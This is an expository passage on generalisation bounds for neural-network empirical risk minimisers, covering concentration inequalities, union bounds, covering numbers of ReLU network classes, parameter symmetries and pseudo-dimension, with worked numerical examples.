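# Concentration bounds for neural-network empirical risk minimisers: covering numbers, Rademacher complexity and union bounds over time steps and tasks

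## Why a trained network needs a bound that holds for all networks at once

Statistical learning theory studies how well a prediction rule's performance on a finite sample carries over to new data. The sample usually consists of n independent pairs, each an input X and a label Y, drawn from one unknown distribution. A loss function scores each prediction against the label. For a rule f, the expected loss R(f) is the mean loss over the distribution, and the average loss Rₙ(f) is the mean loss over the sample. R(f) is the quantity of interest, but it can't be computed because the distribution is unknown, so the theory bounds how far it can be from Rₙ(f), which is easy to compute.

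A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training searches for weights that make the average loss small. Most of the theory analyses an idealised version in which training returns an empirical risk minimiser (ERM), a function in the class with the smallest average loss Rₙ on the sample. The same sample is then used both to select the function and to evaluate it. Rₙ is usually related to the expected loss R through concentration inequalities, which bound the probability that an average is far from its mean, but these assume that the function was fixed before the sample was drawn.

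### One function, fixed in advance

Take a loss with values in [0,1] and a function f that does not depend on the data. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form that von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, use, is

Pr( |Rₙ(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives Hoeffding's inequality as follows. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that R(f) − Rₙ(f) exceeds ε by exp(−ntε) times the expectation of exp(nt(R(f) − Rₙ(f))). Because the sample points are independent, that expectation is a product of n factors, and the product is at most exp(nt²/8). Setting t = 4ε minimises the combined exponent, giving −2nε². The same argument bounds the other tail, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

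Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the half-width sqrt(log(2/δ)/(2n)). With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.0136. So if a fixed classifier errs on 3% of the sample, its true error rate is between about 1.6% and 4.4%, with 95% confidence.

Hoeffding's inequality takes account only of the range of the loss. Bernstein's inequality also takes account of the variance σ². For independent variables with mean m and upper limit b, *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives it as

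Pr( average > m + t ) ≤ exp( −nt² / (2σ² + 2t(b − m)/3) ).

A classifier with a true error rate of 1% has a loss variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With a failure probability of 0.025 on each side, the half-width at n = 10,000 drops from 0.0136 to about 0.0028. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives a variance below one twelfth of the squared range, or 0.083 here, as a sufficient condition for Bernstein's bound to be the tighter one. Comparing the two exponents in the form above confirms this for deviations up to one half, which covers every case of interest. The variance is unknown in practice, so Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the variance measured on the sample.

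### A function chosen after looking at the sample

Neither inequality covers the ERM, as an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf shows. Inputs are uniform on [0,1], and the label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. The rule fₙ returns the stored label at every sample point and +1 everywhere else. Its average loss on the sample is zero, so it is an ERM over the class of all functions. On new data it is wrong whenever the input is below 0.5, which happens half the time. The gap between average and expected loss is therefore 0.5 at every sample size, whereas Hoeffding's inequality allows a fixed rule a gap of only 0.0136 at n = 10,000. A fixed rule with an error rate of one half would label all 10,000 points correctly with probability 2^(−10,000). The memorising rule always does so because it is constructed anew from each sample.

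The proof fails at the product step. Once f depends on the whole sample, the n loss values are no longer independent, and their common mean is no longer R(f).

Memorising is an extreme case, but a milder form of the problem appears whenever there is a choice of rules. Suppose that 1,000 rules guess labels by coin flips and that the sample has 20 points. Each rule has a probability of about 0.006 of getting 16 or more right, so about six of them will probably do so. The rule with the best score will then have an error rate of 20% or less on the sample, although its true error rate is 50%.

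An engineer who only wants a number for one finished network has a way out, which is to hold back some data. Relative to the held-back points the network is a fixed function, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it without change. But this costs data, and it is no help in proving anything about networks that nobody has trained yet, such as how their error should fall with n or grow with their size. For that, the argument has to cover every function that training might return. The relevant quantity is the uniform deviation

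Δ = the supremum, over all f in the class F, of |R(f) − Rₙ(f)|.

Whatever function the sample selects, its own gap is at most Δ.

### Splitting the excess risk

The excess risk of a fitted function fₙ is R(fₙ) − R₀, where R₀ is the smallest expected loss that any function at all can achieve. Let g be the function in F with the smallest expected loss. (If no function attains the minimum, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) Then

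R(fₙ) − R₀ = [R(fₙ) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R₀].

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having to find a good member of F from n observations. The second is the approximation error, which depends on the class and not on the sample. Ko, Suh and Huo (2023), in *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers*, call the estimation error, averaged over samples, the approximate excess risk.

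To bound the estimation error, add and subtract the two average losses:

R(fₙ) − R(g) = [R(fₙ) − Rₙ(fₙ)] + [Rₙ(fₙ) − Rₙ(g)] + [Rₙ(g) − R(g)].

The first and third brackets are each at most Δ. For an exact ERM, the middle bracket is at most zero, because fₙ minimises the average loss over F and g is in F. The estimation error is therefore at most 2Δ.

If training stops short of the minimum, the middle bracket is at most the optimisation error, which is Rₙ(fₙ) minus the smallest average loss in F. The full inequality is then

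excess risk ≤ approximation error + 2Δ + optimisation error.

The split of excess risk into approximation and estimation error is old. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) reports that Bottou and Bousquet presented it in 2008 and already called the tradeoff between the two errors "well known". *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) cites them for the observation that an explicit optimisation term lets the analysis cover algorithms that minimise only approximately. The factor 2 is slightly loose, because the third bracket concerns the single function g, which does not depend on the sample, and so has expectation zero. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this in regression to get a bound on the expected excess risk with one Δ instead of two.

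Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) requires control of the worst function in the class. By a theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf present, ERM is consistent, meaning that R(fₙ) approaches R(g) as n grows, if and only if Δ tends to zero in probability. The theorem concerns minimisers over the whole class, so a particular training algorithm that searches only a small part of the class could in principle do better than Δ suggests.

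### The price of choosing among M functions

Suppose F has M members, all fixed before the sample arrives. The uniform deviation reaches ε only if at least one of M events occurs, the j-th being that function j has a gap of ε or more. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality bounds each of them by 2·exp(−2nε²), so

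Pr(Δ ≥ ε) ≤ 2M·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ sqrt( log(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the values are as follows.

| Number of functions M | log(2M/δ) | Bound on Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.017 |
| 10^6 | 17.5 | 0.030 |
| 10^100 | 233.9 | 0.108 |

Increasing the number of functions M from ten to 10^100 makes the bound only about six times larger, because M enters only through its logarithm. Alquier attributes this logarithmic term to having to learn which of the M predictors is best. The failure probability δ also enters through a logarithm, so the bound grows slowly when the same union bound is applied over many time steps, with a new network fitted at each.

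The bound is useful only while log M is small compared with n. A class that can produce every labelling of n points has at least 2^n members, so the bound is at least sqrt(log(2)/2), or 0.59. The bound should be large here, because such a class can memorise its sample, and the memorising rule had a gap of 0.5.

### Covers: from infinite classes to finite ones

When a network's weights can take any real values in some range, M is infinite and the bound above is vacuous. But the union bound adds a separate failure probability for every function, even though the bounds for two nearly identical functions fail on almost exactly the same samples. It should be enough to count one representative from each group of similar functions.

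Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, give the standard definitions, which start from a fixed distance between functions.

- An ε-covering of F is a finite set of points such that every member of F lies within distance ε of at least one of them. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest such set.
- An ε-packing of F is a set of members of F that are all more than ε apart from one another. The packing number is the size of the largest such set.
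- The metric entropy is log N(ε). Here the logarithm is natural. Ou and Bölcskei work in base 2, and their values need multiplying by 0.693.

On the unit interval, for example, a ball of radius ε covers a length of at most 2ε, so N(ε) is 1/(2ε) rounded up. At ε = 0.1, five balls suffice, centred at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the metric entropy is log 5 ≈ 1.6. The packing number at 0.1 is 10, because eleven points in the interval cannot all be more than 0.1 apart, and the packing number at 0.2 is 5. In general, N(ε) is at least the packing number at 2ε, because two points more than 2ε apart cannot share a ball of radius ε. It is at most the packing number at ε, because a largest ε-packing is also an ε-covering, since any point more than ε from all its members could be added to it. Packings are therefore the usual way to prove lower bounds on covering numbers.

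*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that the cube [−B, B]^q can be covered with at most ⌈B/ε⌉^q balls of radius ε, where distance is the largest coordinate difference and ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. The cube's metric entropy is therefore at most q·log⌈B/ε⌉. This bound grows linearly with the dimension q but only logarithmically with 1/ε. For a network, the q coordinates are the weights.

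The same textbook then shows how a cover replaces an infinite class by a finite one. Measure the distance between two functions by their largest difference over all inputs, and suppose that the loss changes by at most K times the change in the prediction. If f lies within ε of a centre h, then R(f) differs from R(h) by at most Kε, and Rₙ(f) differs from Rₙ(h) by at most Kε as well. The gap of f therefore exceeds the gap of h by at most 2Kε. Applying the finite-class bound to the N(ε) centres gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

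Δ ≤ sqrt( log(2N(ε)/δ) / (2n) ) + 2Kε.

The last term is the rounding error from using each centre in place of every member of F in its ball. The centres should belong to F so that their losses stay in [0,1]. Replacing a centre outside F with a member of F from its ball at most doubles the radius. A smaller ε lowers the rounding error and raises N(ε), but the bound depends only on the logarithm of N(ε), so ε can be very small.

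For example, let F be the set of all constant predictions between 0 and 1, with labels in [0,1] and the absolute difference as the loss, so that K = 1. At ε = 0.001 the cover has 500 members. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.022 and the rounding error is 0.002. They add up to a bound of 0.024 for this uncountable class, which is smaller than the bound for the million functions in the table.

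### The network class and a running example

A feedforward network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix A and adds a vector b, an operation known as an affine map. After every layer except the last, the network replaces each negative entry by zero. This operation, max(x, 0), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Four numbers describe the class:

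- S, the number of parameters, counting all entries of the matrices A and the vectors b
- L, the number of affine layers
- W, the maximal width, that is, the largest number of units in a layer
- B, the largest absolute value that any parameter may take

*Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) counts only hidden layers, so its L is one smaller than the L used here. It also fixes B = 1 and limits the number of nonzero parameters.

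The running example has 10 inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units each, and one output, so L = 5 and W = 100. The first layer has 10 × 100 matrix entries and 100 additive terms, for a total of 1,100 parameters. Each of the next three layers has 100 × 100 + 100 = 10,100 parameters, and the last has 101. The total is S = 31,501, which matches the general formula of Jiao and colleagues.

A computer that stores each parameter in 32 bits can represent at most 2^(32 × 31,501) networks of this shape, so log M is at most about 699,000. At n = 10,000, the finite-class bound on Δ is then 5.9, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 35 million sample points.

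### What training does not guarantee

The ERM is an idealisation, and without a limit on the weights it may not exist. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* considers networks of the form ReLU(kx + 1) − ReLU(kx). As k grows, they approach a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. ReLU networks are continuous, so none can equal that function, and a search for the best approximation drives the weights to infinity. If all weights lie in [−B, B] and the loss is continuous, a minimiser exists because the average loss is a continuous function of the weights on a closed and bounded set.

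Training may not find that minimum, because the average loss is generally not convex in the weights. Jiao and colleagues point out that convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, does not control the distance to the global minimum. Schmidt-Hieber considers gradient descent unlikely to reach the global minimum without first getting stuck in a local one. His theorem includes an explicit term for the expected gap between the average loss that training reaches and its global minimum. The classical analyses that Jiao and colleagues survey set this term to zero, although their review also covers proofs for projected gradient descent on specially structured networks.

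The uniform deviation bound R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + Δ holds for every network in the class, so it still applies when training does not reach the global minimum of the training loss. The bound comparing the trained network with the best network in the class gains an extra term, the optimisation error, which is the gap between the trained network's training loss and that minimum. The training loss sometimes shows that this error is small. Because a loss is never negative, a network with an average training loss of 0.001 is within 0.001 of the global minimum. In regression with noisy labels, the minimum over the class can be well above zero, and then the optimisation error is usually unknown.

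## Covering a network class by rounding its weights

The bound on Δ requires a cover of the functions that the networks compute, which we can build from a grid over their possible weights, the cube [−B, B]^S. To do this, we first bound how much a small change in the weights can change a network's output. Rounding every weight to a nearby grid point then gives a finite set of networks such that every network in the class is close to one of them.

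### How far a small change in the weights moves the output

Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024), in *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, prove such a limit for inputs in [0,1]^d and B ≥ 1. Take two networks with the same layer widths, and suppose that no parameter of one differs from the matching parameter of the other by more than η. Then at every input their outputs differ by at most

L(W+1)^L · B^(L−1) · η.

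The proof works through the network layer by layer. Let y_k be the vector that the k-th affine map produces, before the ReLU, and let |y_k| be the largest absolute value among its entries. The proof begins with a bound on size:

|y_k| ≤ (W+1)^k · B^k.

In the first layer, each entry is a sum of at most W products, each at most B in absolute value, plus a bias of at most B, so it is at most (W+1)B. In layer k, the incoming values are at most (W+1)^(k−1)·B^(k−1), because the ReLU never increases an absolute value. The new entries are then at most WB·(W+1)^(k−1)·B^(k−1) + B, which is at most (W+1)^k·B^k.

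Now let D_k be the largest difference between the entries of y_k in the two networks. The claim is that

D_k ≤ k(W+1)^k · B^(k−1) · η.

Both networks receive the same input, so in the first layer only the parameters differ, and D₁ is at most Wη + η. In a later layer the difference has three sources.

- The matrices differ by up to η per entry, and they multiply up to W incoming values. This adds at most Wη·(W+1)^(k−1)·B^(k−1).
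- The incoming values already differ by up to D_(k−1), and the ReLU never increases a difference. A matrix with entries of at most B turns this into at most WB·D_(k−1).
- The additive terms differ by at most η.

The claim for layer k−1 bounds the middle term by (k−1)·W(W+1)^(k−1)·B^(k−1)·η. The three terms then sum to at most kW(W+1)^(k−1)·B^(k−1)·η + η, which is at most k(W+1)^k·B^(k−1)·η. Setting k = L completes the proof.

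For the running example with B = 1, the factor in front of η is 5 × 101^5, or about 5.3 × 10^10. Some networks in the class come close to this bound. If every matrix entry is 1, every additive term is 0 and every input is 1, the units of the four hidden layers produce 10, 1,000, 100,000 and 10^7, and the output is 10^9. Lowering every matrix entry by a small η then lowers the output by about 5 × 10^9·η, which is within a factor of 11 of the bound. Such a network would be a poor predictor of labels between 0 and 1, but the cover must still account for it because it belongs to the class.

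### Rounding and counting

Ou and Bölcskei build their cover by rounding every weight towards zero to a multiple of 2^(−b). Rounding in this direction keeps the weight inside [−B, B] and moves it by at most 2^(−b). By the perturbation bound, the rounded networks form an ε-covering as soon as L(W+1)^L·B^(L−1)·2^(−b) is at most ε. The number of binary digits after the point is therefore

b = ⌈ log₂( L(W+1)^L · B^(L−1) / ε ) ⌉.

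The interval [−B, B] contains at most 2B·2^b + 1 multiples of 2^(−b). A network of fixed shape has S parameters, each of which takes one of these values, so

log N(ε) ≤ S · log( 2B·2^b + 1 ).

The distance between two networks is again the largest difference between their outputs over all inputs. An average difference is never larger, so the same networks also form a cover in every averaged distance.

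In the running example with B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the logarithm inside the brackets is 42.3, so b = 43. The grid has 2^44 + 1 points, or 44 bits per weight including the sign. For 31,501 weights, the total is about 1.39 million bits, or 961,000 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

This is more than the 699,000 nats for all networks of the same shape with 32-bit parameters, so the cover is larger than the set of networks the computer can store. For stored networks, counting them directly is better because the count is smaller and there is no rounding error. If the loss changes by at most the change in the prediction, the bound on Δ from the cover falls to 0.1 only at about 75 million sample points.

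Ou and Bölcskei state their theorem for the class of all networks with depth at most L, width at most W and weights of at most B. For B ≥ 1 and ε below 1/2,

log N(ε) ≤ C · W²L · log( (W+1)^L · B^L / ε ), with C = 30.

The constant is the same for every logarithm base, because changing the base multiplies both sides equally. For the running example, the right-hand side is about 60 million bits, 43 times the direct count. Most of the excess comes from a loose bound on the number of grid networks, which counts 5W²L = 250,000 weights instead of 31,501. Two further simplifications of the expression inside the logarithm increase the bound by a factor of about 5. Ou and Bölcskei say that the upper bound contains no new idea and that they give the full proof partly to keep track of the constants. The theorem is well suited to showing how entropy grows with network size, but for the entropy of one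 particular network the direct count is much better and no harder to compute.

### Why depth appears twice

The factor W²L is the number of weights, up to a constant. The logarithm is the number of digits that each weight needs, and it splits into

L·log(W+1) + L·log B + log(1/ε).

The last term comes from the accuracy required of the output. The term L·log(W+1) arises because an error in an early layer passes through all later layers, and each of them can multiply it by about W. To keep the final error below ε, every weight needs roughly log₂(W+1) extra binary digits per layer. A deeper network therefore needs more digits for each weight, in addition to having more weights. In B^L, error amplification contributes B^(L−1), and the length of the interval that the grid has to fill contributes the remaining B.

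Of the 42.3 digits in the running example, 33.3 come from amplification through the layers, 6.6 from the accuracy ε, and 2.3 from the factor L in front of the perturbation bound. Changing one feature of the example at a time changes the direct count as follows.

| Change to the running example | Parameters S | Bits per weight | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31,501 | 44 | 0.96 million |
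| ε = 0.0001 instead of 0.01 | 31,501 | 50 | 1.09 million |
| B = 10 instead of 1 | 31,501 | 60.3 | 1.32 million |
| W = 200 instead of 100 | 123,001 | 49 | 4.18 million |
| L = 10 instead of 5 | 82,001 | 78 | 4.43 million |

At a fixed ε and B = 1, the entropy bound grows like W²L²·log W. Doubling the depth multiplies the bound by 4.6, slightly more than doubling the width does, although it adds far fewer parameters. Making ε a hundred times smaller raises the bound by only 14%.

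The bound also grows without limit as B increases. If the weights are unbounded, the covering number in this distance is infinite, so a different kind of argument is needed.

### Sparse networks and low-precision weights

Schmidt-Hieber's class limits the number of nonzero parameters, which reduces the count. Suppose that at most s of the S parameters are nonzero. Rounding towards zero leaves the zeros in place, so a grid network is determined by the positions of its s possibly nonzero weights and by their values. There are "S choose s" sets of positions, and hence

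log N(ε) ≤ log(S choose s) + s · log( 2B·2^b + 1 ).

If a tenth of the weights in the running example may be nonzero, s is 3,150. The values then take 138,600 bits and the choice of positions takes about 14,800, or 4.7 bits per nonzero weight. The total is about 106,000 nats, roughly a ninth of the entropy of the full class. The bits for positions are needed because training picks the positions after seeing the sample. They would not be needed if the pattern of zeros were fixed in advance.

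The number of position sets is at most S^s, so the choice never costs more than log S per nonzero weight. That is at most of the same order as the L·log(W+1) already present, and a general bound can absorb it into the constant. Ou and Bölcskei accordingly obtain an entropy of at most a constant times

min{s, W²L} · log( (W+1)^L · B^L / ε ),

provided that s is at least as large as both W and L. Their lower bound for sparse networks has the same form but with a smaller width inside the logarithm, about sqrt(s/L) when this is below W. The two can therefore differ by a logarithmic factor in the width.

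Low-precision weights reduce the count in a different way. Suppose that each weight has a + 1 binary digits before the point and b after it, where b is now a property of the hardware and not a choice in the proof. For sufficiently wide and deep networks, Ou and Bölcskei show that the entropy in bits is, up to constant factors,

W²L · min{ a + b, log₂( (W+1)^L · 2^(aL) / ε ) }.

At a large radius, the class has entropy of the same order of magnitude as a class with real-valued weights. Below a radius of about (W+1)^L·2^(aL)/2^(a+b), the entropy stops growing because the class contains only finitely many networks. With 8 bits per parameter, log M in the running example is at most 175,000 nats, however small ε is.

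Weight precision and depth can partly replace each other. Ou and colleagues show how to convert a network with high-precision weights into a deeper network with low-precision weights that computes the same function.

### Why a cleverer cover would not help much

Rounding is only one way to choose the centres of a cover, and a better choice might need far fewer of them. Ou and Bölcskei rule out any improvement beyond a constant factor when W and L are both at least 60. In that case

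log N(ε) ≥ c · W²L · log( (W+1)^L · B^L / ε ),

where c > 0 does not depend on the network. They found no earlier explicit lower bounds on these covering numbers in the literature.

Since N(ε) is at least the packing number at 2ε, it is enough to find many networks that are pairwise more than 2ε apart. The proof looks for them among functions of a single input on [0,1] that consist of straight pieces. Their slope can change only at the points 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, and their absolute value never exceeds a height E. Such a function has a height to choose at each breakpoint, and the number of clearly distinct heights grows with E/ε. Measuring distance by the average absolute difference, Ou and Bölcskei show that the logarithm of the packing number at 2ε is at least

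m · log⌈ E / (8εm) ⌉.

Two constructions show that networks can produce these functions with a large m and a very large E. A network with width 20u, 30v layers and weights of at most 1 can realise every such function with u²v breakpoints, as long as E is small enough. The number of breakpoints is thus of order W²L, the same as the number of weights. Adding another 30v layers and allowing weights up to B throughout multiplies the height by B^(60v)·(10u)^(30v), which makes log E of order L·log(WB). The amplification that required finer rounding in the upper bound therefore also increases the number of different functions. Multiplying the number of breakpoints by log(E/ε) gives W²L·(L·log(WB) + log(1/ε)), which has the same form as the upper bound.

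The enormous outputs of these functions do not seem to be the only reason that depth appears twice. Consider all functions on [0,1] that stay between −1 and 1 and whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Ou and colleagues show that sufficiently large networks with weights of at most 1 approximate every one of them to within a constant times 1/(W²L²·log W). This function class has entropy of at least a constant times 1/ε at radius ε. A cover of the networks is also a somewhat coarser cover of everything they approximate. At a radius of order 1/(W²L²·log W), the networks must therefore have entropy of order W²L²·log W or more, even after clipping their outputs to [−1, 1].

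The lower bound limits how far networks can be compressed. If one class of networks can exactly reproduce every network in another, its W²L must be at least a constant fraction of the other's. A similar limit applies to quantisation, which replaces real-valued weights with values from a finite set. To approximate every network in the class to within κ, the weights need a number of bits of order log₂((W+1)^L·B^L/κ), even if the quantised network is chosen as a whole instead of by rounding each weight separately. Both limits concern the worst network in the class, and a particular trained network may tolerate much coarser weights.

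The constants in the theorem are too far apart to give useful numbers. The proof yields c = 1/(4·40²·120²), or about 1.1 × 10^(−8), and the ratio of C to c is 2.8 billion. For W = L = 60, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.85 bits and the upper bound is 2.3 billion bits. An earlier line of the proof gives a lower bound of 119 bits, so much of the loss comes from simplifying the expression afterwards. Ou and Bölcskei say they chose the constants for ease of exposition and that improvements are possible. The theorem does establish how entropy grows with width, depth, weight size and accuracy. Its upper bound covers the running example, but its lower bound does not, because L is only 5 there.

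### Different weights, same function

Another reason the count of grid networks is too high is that many weight settings produce exactly the same function. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and additive term by a positive number λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the function unchanged, because max(λt, 0) = λ·max(t, 0). So does swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their connections.

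Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, work out what these symmetries do to the covering number. Let H be the number of hidden units that one can rescale independently, and let G be the number of ways to reorder the units within their layers. For a fully connected network, H is the total number of hidden units and G is the product of the factorials of the hidden widths. The upper bound is then

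N(ε) ≤ (C₊/G) · ε^(−(S−H)),

where C₊ depends on the architecture, on B and on the size of the inputs. Plain rounding gives a bound of order ε^(−S). Guohao Shen had already divided that bound by G in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks Through Functional Equivalence* (2024), but kept the exponent S.

The exponent is smaller because the units can be rescaled to put the weights on certain faces of the cube [−B, B]^S, each of dimension S − H. These faces still contain a representative of every function in the class, so a grid on them is enough. Grid networks that differ only in the order of their units compute the same function, so each group of such networks needs only one centre. Most groups have G members, but some have fewer, for instance when two units have identical weights. Deng and colleagues count the groups with Burnside's lemma, a standard formula for counting objects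 up to symmetry.

In the running example, H is 400, so the exponent falls by 1.3%, from 31,501 to 31,101. G is (100!)^4, and its logarithm is about 1,455 nats, or 0.15% of the entropy from direct counting. The combined saving is therefore between 1% and 2%. Deng and colleagues describe both reductions as lower-order corrections in wide networks, because each hidden unit has only one scale but about W incoming weights.

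Even this small saving disappears in their explicit bound, which gives about 1.04 million nats for the running example, compared with 961,000 from plain rounding. The bound is larger because its constants amount to 48 bits per weight instead of 44, and the smaller exponent makes up for this only at radii below 10^(−80).

The symmetries matter more in small, shallow networks. With one input and a single hidden layer of 128 units, S is 385 and H is 128, so the exponent falls by a third. Accounting for the reordering of units divides the bound by 128!, about 3.9 × 10^215. At ε = 0.01, the smaller exponent divides it by a further 10^256, ignoring the change in the constants.

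Deng and colleagues give two reasons why further symmetries could not reduce the exponent again. They prove that rescaling and reordering are the only function-preserving maps of the whole parameter space among quasianalytic maps, a broad family of smooth maps that are determined by their Taylor series at any single point. Individual networks can have more freedom. For example, if all outgoing weights of a unit are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. But no quasianalytic map extends such special cases to the whole space.

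The more direct reason is that, for hidden widths of at least two and any depth, N(ε) is at least a constant times ε^(−(S−H)), where the constant again depends on the architecture. Together with the upper bound, this lower bound determines the exponent exactly. Ou and Bölcskei determine the exponent only up to a constant factor, but their bounds show how the entropy depends on width and depth. Deng and colleagues prove that the factor G also belongs in the lower bound as ε tends to zero for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they prove this only by assuming that almost every function in the class determines its weights up to rescaling and reordering. Which deep architectures satisfy this assumption is an open question.

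### Counting independent directions numerically

The proof of the lower bound uses a weight setting at which S − H directions of change have independent effects on the output. Deng and colleagues looked for such settings in nine small architectures: three fully connected, three convolutional (each layer applies the same small filters across an image) and three residual (shortcuts add the input of a block to its output). For each network they drew random weights, then adjusted them so that every hidden unit was active on some of 2S random inputs and inactive on the others. They then computed the derivative of the output with respect to every parameter at 8S inputs. The number of independent directions is the rank of the resulting matrix, which they estimated by counting the singular values larger than 10^(−10) times the largest one. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

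They also tested HardTanh, an activation that clips its input to [−1, 1]. It bends at two points, and rescaling a unit changes the distance between them, so the rescaling symmetry fails when a unit's inputs cross both bends. The average ranks for five of the nine architectures were as follows.

| Network and hidden sizes | S | S − H | Rank with ReLU | Rank with HardTanh, both bends crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
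| Fully connected, 4-4 | 45 | 37 | 37 | 45 |
| Fully connected, 16-16-8 | 497 | 457 | 457 | 497 |
| Fully connected, 32-32-32-16 | 2,817 | 2,705 | 2,705 | 2,817 |
| Convolutional, 8-12-16-8 | 3,869 | 3,825 | 3,825 | 3,869 |
| Residual, 8 and inner 8-12-8 | 4,173 | 4,137 | 4,137 | 4,173 |

With ReLU, the rank was S − H for every architecture and seed. In convolutional networks, H counts filters rather than positions in the image, because all positions share the same weights. In residual networks, H excludes the blocks' outputs, because the shortcut ties their scale to that of the block's input. With HardTanh, the rank was S whenever the inputs crossed both bends. When they crossed only one, the rank fell to S − H in fully connected networks, but convolutional and residual networks showed the same drop only after a change in their padding.

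The results hardly depend on the cutoff for the singular values. Lowering it to 10^(−12) changed none of the 210 ranks, and raising it to 10^(−8) changed three. The networks were untrained and had at most 4,173 parameters, but this matters little because the lower bound requires only one suitable weight setting per architecture. The rank gives no information about G because it describes small changes around a single weight setting, whereas reordering the units produces a distant one.

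## Covers based on combinatorial dimension and on weight norms

Rounding the weights gives a finite cover only if the weights have a known bound B, and the entropy of that cover is proportional to the number of weights S, even when the weights are small. A cover based on the pseudo-dimension of the class doesn't require a bound on the weights. The entropy of a cover based on the norms of the weight matrices has no factor S. Both of these covers use a distance that compares functions only at the n sample points. Their centres therefore depend on the sample, so using them to bound Δ takes an extra step, which the next section explains.

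### Pseudo-dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number m of points on which the class can produce all 2^m labellings. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2019), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, give the version for real-valued functions, the pseudo-dimension P. It is the largest m for which there are m inputs, each with its own threshold, such that for every subset of the inputs, some function in the class exceeds the threshold at exactly the inputs in that subset.

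The constant predictions from the earlier example have pseudo-dimension 1, because any constant that exceeds the higher of two thresholds also exceeds the lower one. Clipping the outputs of a class to [0, 1] never raises its pseudo-dimension, because clipping doesn't change whether an output exceeds a threshold inside that interval.

Bartlett and colleagues bound P for a ReLU network by fixing m inputs and letting the weights vary. They use Warren's lemma that M polynomials of degree at most D in V variables, with V ≤ M, take at most 2·(2eMD/V)^V different combinations of signs.

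In the first layer, the value that a unit feeds into its ReLU is linear in the weights. The signs of these values, over all units and all m inputs, divide the space of weights into regions. Inside one region, each first-layer unit is either on or off for each input, so the value that a second-layer unit feeds into its ReLU is a fixed polynomial of degree 2. The signs of these polynomials divide each region further. In layer i the degree is at most i, and each region splits into at most

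2 · (2e · m · i · k_i / S_i)^(S_i)

parts, where k_i is the number of units in layer i and S_i is the number of parameters in layers 1 to i. The number of above/below patterns is at most the product of these expressions over all layers. The class can produce all 2^m patterns only if this product is at least 2^m, and solving for m gives

P ≤ L + (S₁ + … + S_L) · log₂( 4eR · log₂(2eR) ), with R = k₁ + 2k₂ + … + L·k_L.

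Bartlett and colleagues state this for the VC dimension. Subtracting a threshold from the output changes only the constant term of the last polynomials, so the same count works for the pseudo-dimension. The sum S₁ + … + S_L is at most S·L, so P is at most of order S·L·log S. Weights near the input contribute more to the sum because they appear in the polynomials of every later layer. In the running example, the sum is 96,501, about three times S, and the bound on P is 1.65 million, or 52 per parameter.

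### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Some networks can realise arbitrary labels on many more points than they have parameters. For large enough L and S/L, Bartlett and colleagues construct a network with at most S parameters and L layers whose VC dimension is at least a constant times S·L·log(S/L). The upper and lower bounds have the same order when L is below about S^0.99, a condition that practical networks easily satisfy.

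Each input in the construction encodes a pair (j, i) with an arbitrary label. For each j, a single weight a_j stores the labels of all pairs (j, i) as its binary digits. The first layer selects a_j, and the remaining layers extract its digits and output the i-th one. An older construction extracted one digit at a time and reached order S·L, and extracting the digits in blocks adds a logarithmic factor.

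For example, with 50 digits per weight and blocks of five, a network with 15,442 parameters in 53 layers can produce every labelling of 500,000 points. Some of its weights are as large as 2^52. The construction needs at least eight layers, so it gives no lower bound for the running example.

### From the dimension to a cover

Suppose that the outputs lie in [0, 1], and compare a function with each multiple of ε at each sample point. This makes about n/ε comparisons. Two functions with the same results differ by at most ε at every sample point, so one representative for each pattern of results is enough for a cover. By Sauer's lemma, a class of pseudo-dimension P produces at most (eq/P)^P patterns on q comparisons. Hence

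log N(ε) ≤ P · log( e·n / (ε·P) ).

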